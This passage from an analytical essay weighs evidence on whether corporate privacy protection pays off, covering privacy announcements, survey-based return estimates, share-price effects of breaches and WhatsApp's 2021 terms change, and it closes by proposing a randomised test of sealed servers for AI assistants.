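The effect was stronger for companies that had suffered breaches and for brands people already liked, and weaker for companies that depend on personal data, such as social media platforms. "Customers frequently view privacy pledges from these firms as reactive or insincere," Chisam says in Irwin-Gish (2026), *Research Shows How Companies Can Gain Advantage by Prioritizing Customer Privacy*. Meta and Google are therefore in the worst position to gain from a privacy promise. A guarantee that outsiders can check might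 help them more, but the research covered only announcements and reputations.

The wording of privacy announcements also seems to matter a good deal. Foster School's *Turning Data Privacy Into a Business Asset*, a university article about the research, reports that announcements about caring for customers did better than those about threats and defence. Only 26% of companies used the best approach, and their financial returns were 122% higher than average. That could still be a small difference. If the average announcement raised a share price by 0.5%, a return 122% higher would be about 1.1%. If investors respond to the wording, a company that spends heavily on engineering may gain no more than one that writes its announcements well.

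Avramidis, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Customer data privacy & security as a firm strategy*, found that companies that compete on privacy can have lower revenue, or a lower market value relative to what they have invested, but face less risk of lawsuits and less need to hold cash. This trade-off resembles insurance, which usually costs money in an ordinary year and pays off in a bad one. The researchers used a statistical method meant to rule out the possibility that companies turn to privacy because they are already struggling. They also found that companies put more effort into privacy when competition increases, which fits the economic argument that dominant platforms have less reason to protect it.

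### Surveys that put a number on the return

Companies that sell privacy products and services often report higher returns. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has reported that organisations get back about 1.6 times what they spend on privacy. The figure comes from privacy and security professionals' estimates of the costs and benefits. Few of them can know how many customers stayed because of privacy, and many have a reason to justify their budgets. The survey also does not compare these organisations with similar ones that spent less. Some of them may get that return, but the survey could produce the same figure even if the real return were zero.

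Secondary accounts can also make research sound more favorable than it is. *Privacy Compliance Isn’t Killing Your Data Strategy* (2026), an article by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, presents the receipt study as proof that getting data through compliance costs less than paying users. Demirci and colleagues do not estimate the cost of compliance, and by their own figures the payments would be tiny. They do write that privacy protections can influence people as much as financial incentives can, but those incentives are fractions of a cent.

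Barnes & Thornburg's *Data Privacy Is a Growth Strategy*, a law firm's summary of the research on announcements, highlights a gain of nearly $870 million in shareholder value. The importance of that gain depends on the size of the company. It is 0.9% of the value of a company worth $100 billion and 0.03% of one worth $3 trillion. Ordinary trading moves a share price by more than that on most days.

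### What happens after a breach

Protection could also pay by preventing breaches that lower a company's share price. In an early study, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang analyzed share prices after companies exposed personal data through hacking, lost equipment or careless handling. Prices fell on the day of the announcement and a little further the next day. The effect then shrank until it was indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. Such a short dip costs a company little unless it needs to sell shares at the time.

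Investors may have begun to react more harshly to breaches since then. Power Systems Design, a trade publication, reports that Motoki and Pinto also examined 62 breaches. Under the GDPR, a breach was associated with a fall in share price of up to 5.3% over the five days around the announcement, compared with companies not covered by the law. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $5.3 billion, many times the gain that Barnes & Thornburg quotes for good privacy practices. But the sample is small, 5.3% is the upper end, and five days is too short to see whether the price recovered. The comparison also suggests that the law affects the share price as well as the breach, perhaps because investors expect fines.

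A careful company's shares can also suffer when a competitor is careless with data. After criminals stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the shares of other American retailers also did worse than expected. A sealed server would not protect its owner from investors' suspicion after a competitor's breach unless they understood how it differs from an ordinary server.

### WhatsApp in January 2021

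Users can react faster than investors when they think a company has broken a promise. In January 2021, WhatsApp told people to accept new privacy terms or lose access to their accounts. Millions installed Signal or Telegram within days, and WhatsApp postponed the change from February to May. Many people believed Facebook (now Meta) would start reading their private messages, but the new terms mostly concerned chats with businesses and left private messages encrypted end to end.

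WhatsApp's user numbers show no lasting damage, having grown from about two billion in 2020 to more than three billion by 2025. Many people who installed another app presumably kept WhatsApp as well, because their friends and relatives were still on it. This fits the economic prediction that protecting data adds little to user loyalty when users cannot easily leave. An AI assistant may be easier to replace, since users don't need their friends and relatives to use the same one, although a long stored history would discourage switching.

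People left because they thought the encryption was about to change, even though it was the same before and after the announcement. Meta's sealed servers could likewise fail commercially if users concluded that AI in their chats means Meta is reading their messages.

### What people say and what they do

Protection would be easy to sell if people acted on their stated concerns. The Advertising Club's *Privacy, Trust and AI* summarises two American surveys, of 4,014 people in November 2025 and 1,245 people in January 2026. It reports that 68% of consumers strongly believe that privacy is basic. Foster School's article adds that most customers say they have avoided a brand because they did not trust it with their data. People can give such answers without giving anything up, and they may not remember correctly why they avoided a brand.

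Economists compared what users of Alipay, a Chinese payment app, said about privacy in a survey with how many outside services they had allowed to use their data. Users who said they were more worried had given about as many permissions as everyone else. The economists explain this by arguing that people who use more digital services both gain more from sharing data and have more reason to worry about it. On this view, these users do worry about privacy but value the services more.

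Protection would earn a platform owner nothing if users' stated concerns about privacy were insincere. But users may share data reluctantly because they want the service. Protection might then make them happier without changing how much they share, so the owner would see no difference in its data. The rise in disclosure that Karnam and colleagues found in ChatGPT histories is consistent with both explanations.

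*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* argues that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Consumer companies cite the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do to justify existing uses of data, while the companies' own surveys find that people consider those uses creepy. The argument is sound as ethics, because accepting the only terms on offer does not show that someone likes them. It is less useful for estimating a platform owner's returns, which depend on what people do.

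For AI assistants, the behaviour to measure is whether users disclose private facts, such as a test result, and evidence from receipts, share prices and messaging apps is only a distant substitute. McCall and colleagues came closer by describing trusted execution environments to people, but they asked about willingness and did not observe use. A platform owner could test the effect directly by moving a random third of its users to sealed servers and telling them, moving another third without telling them, and leaving the rest where they were. If only the first group asked more health questions or stayed longer, the owner would know that the return comes from users' awareness of the protection. Comparing the second group with the third would show whether the sealed servers made the assistant slower or worse. The owner would have to measure all this without reading the questions, for example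 by having users' phones count health questions and add noise before reporting the totals.
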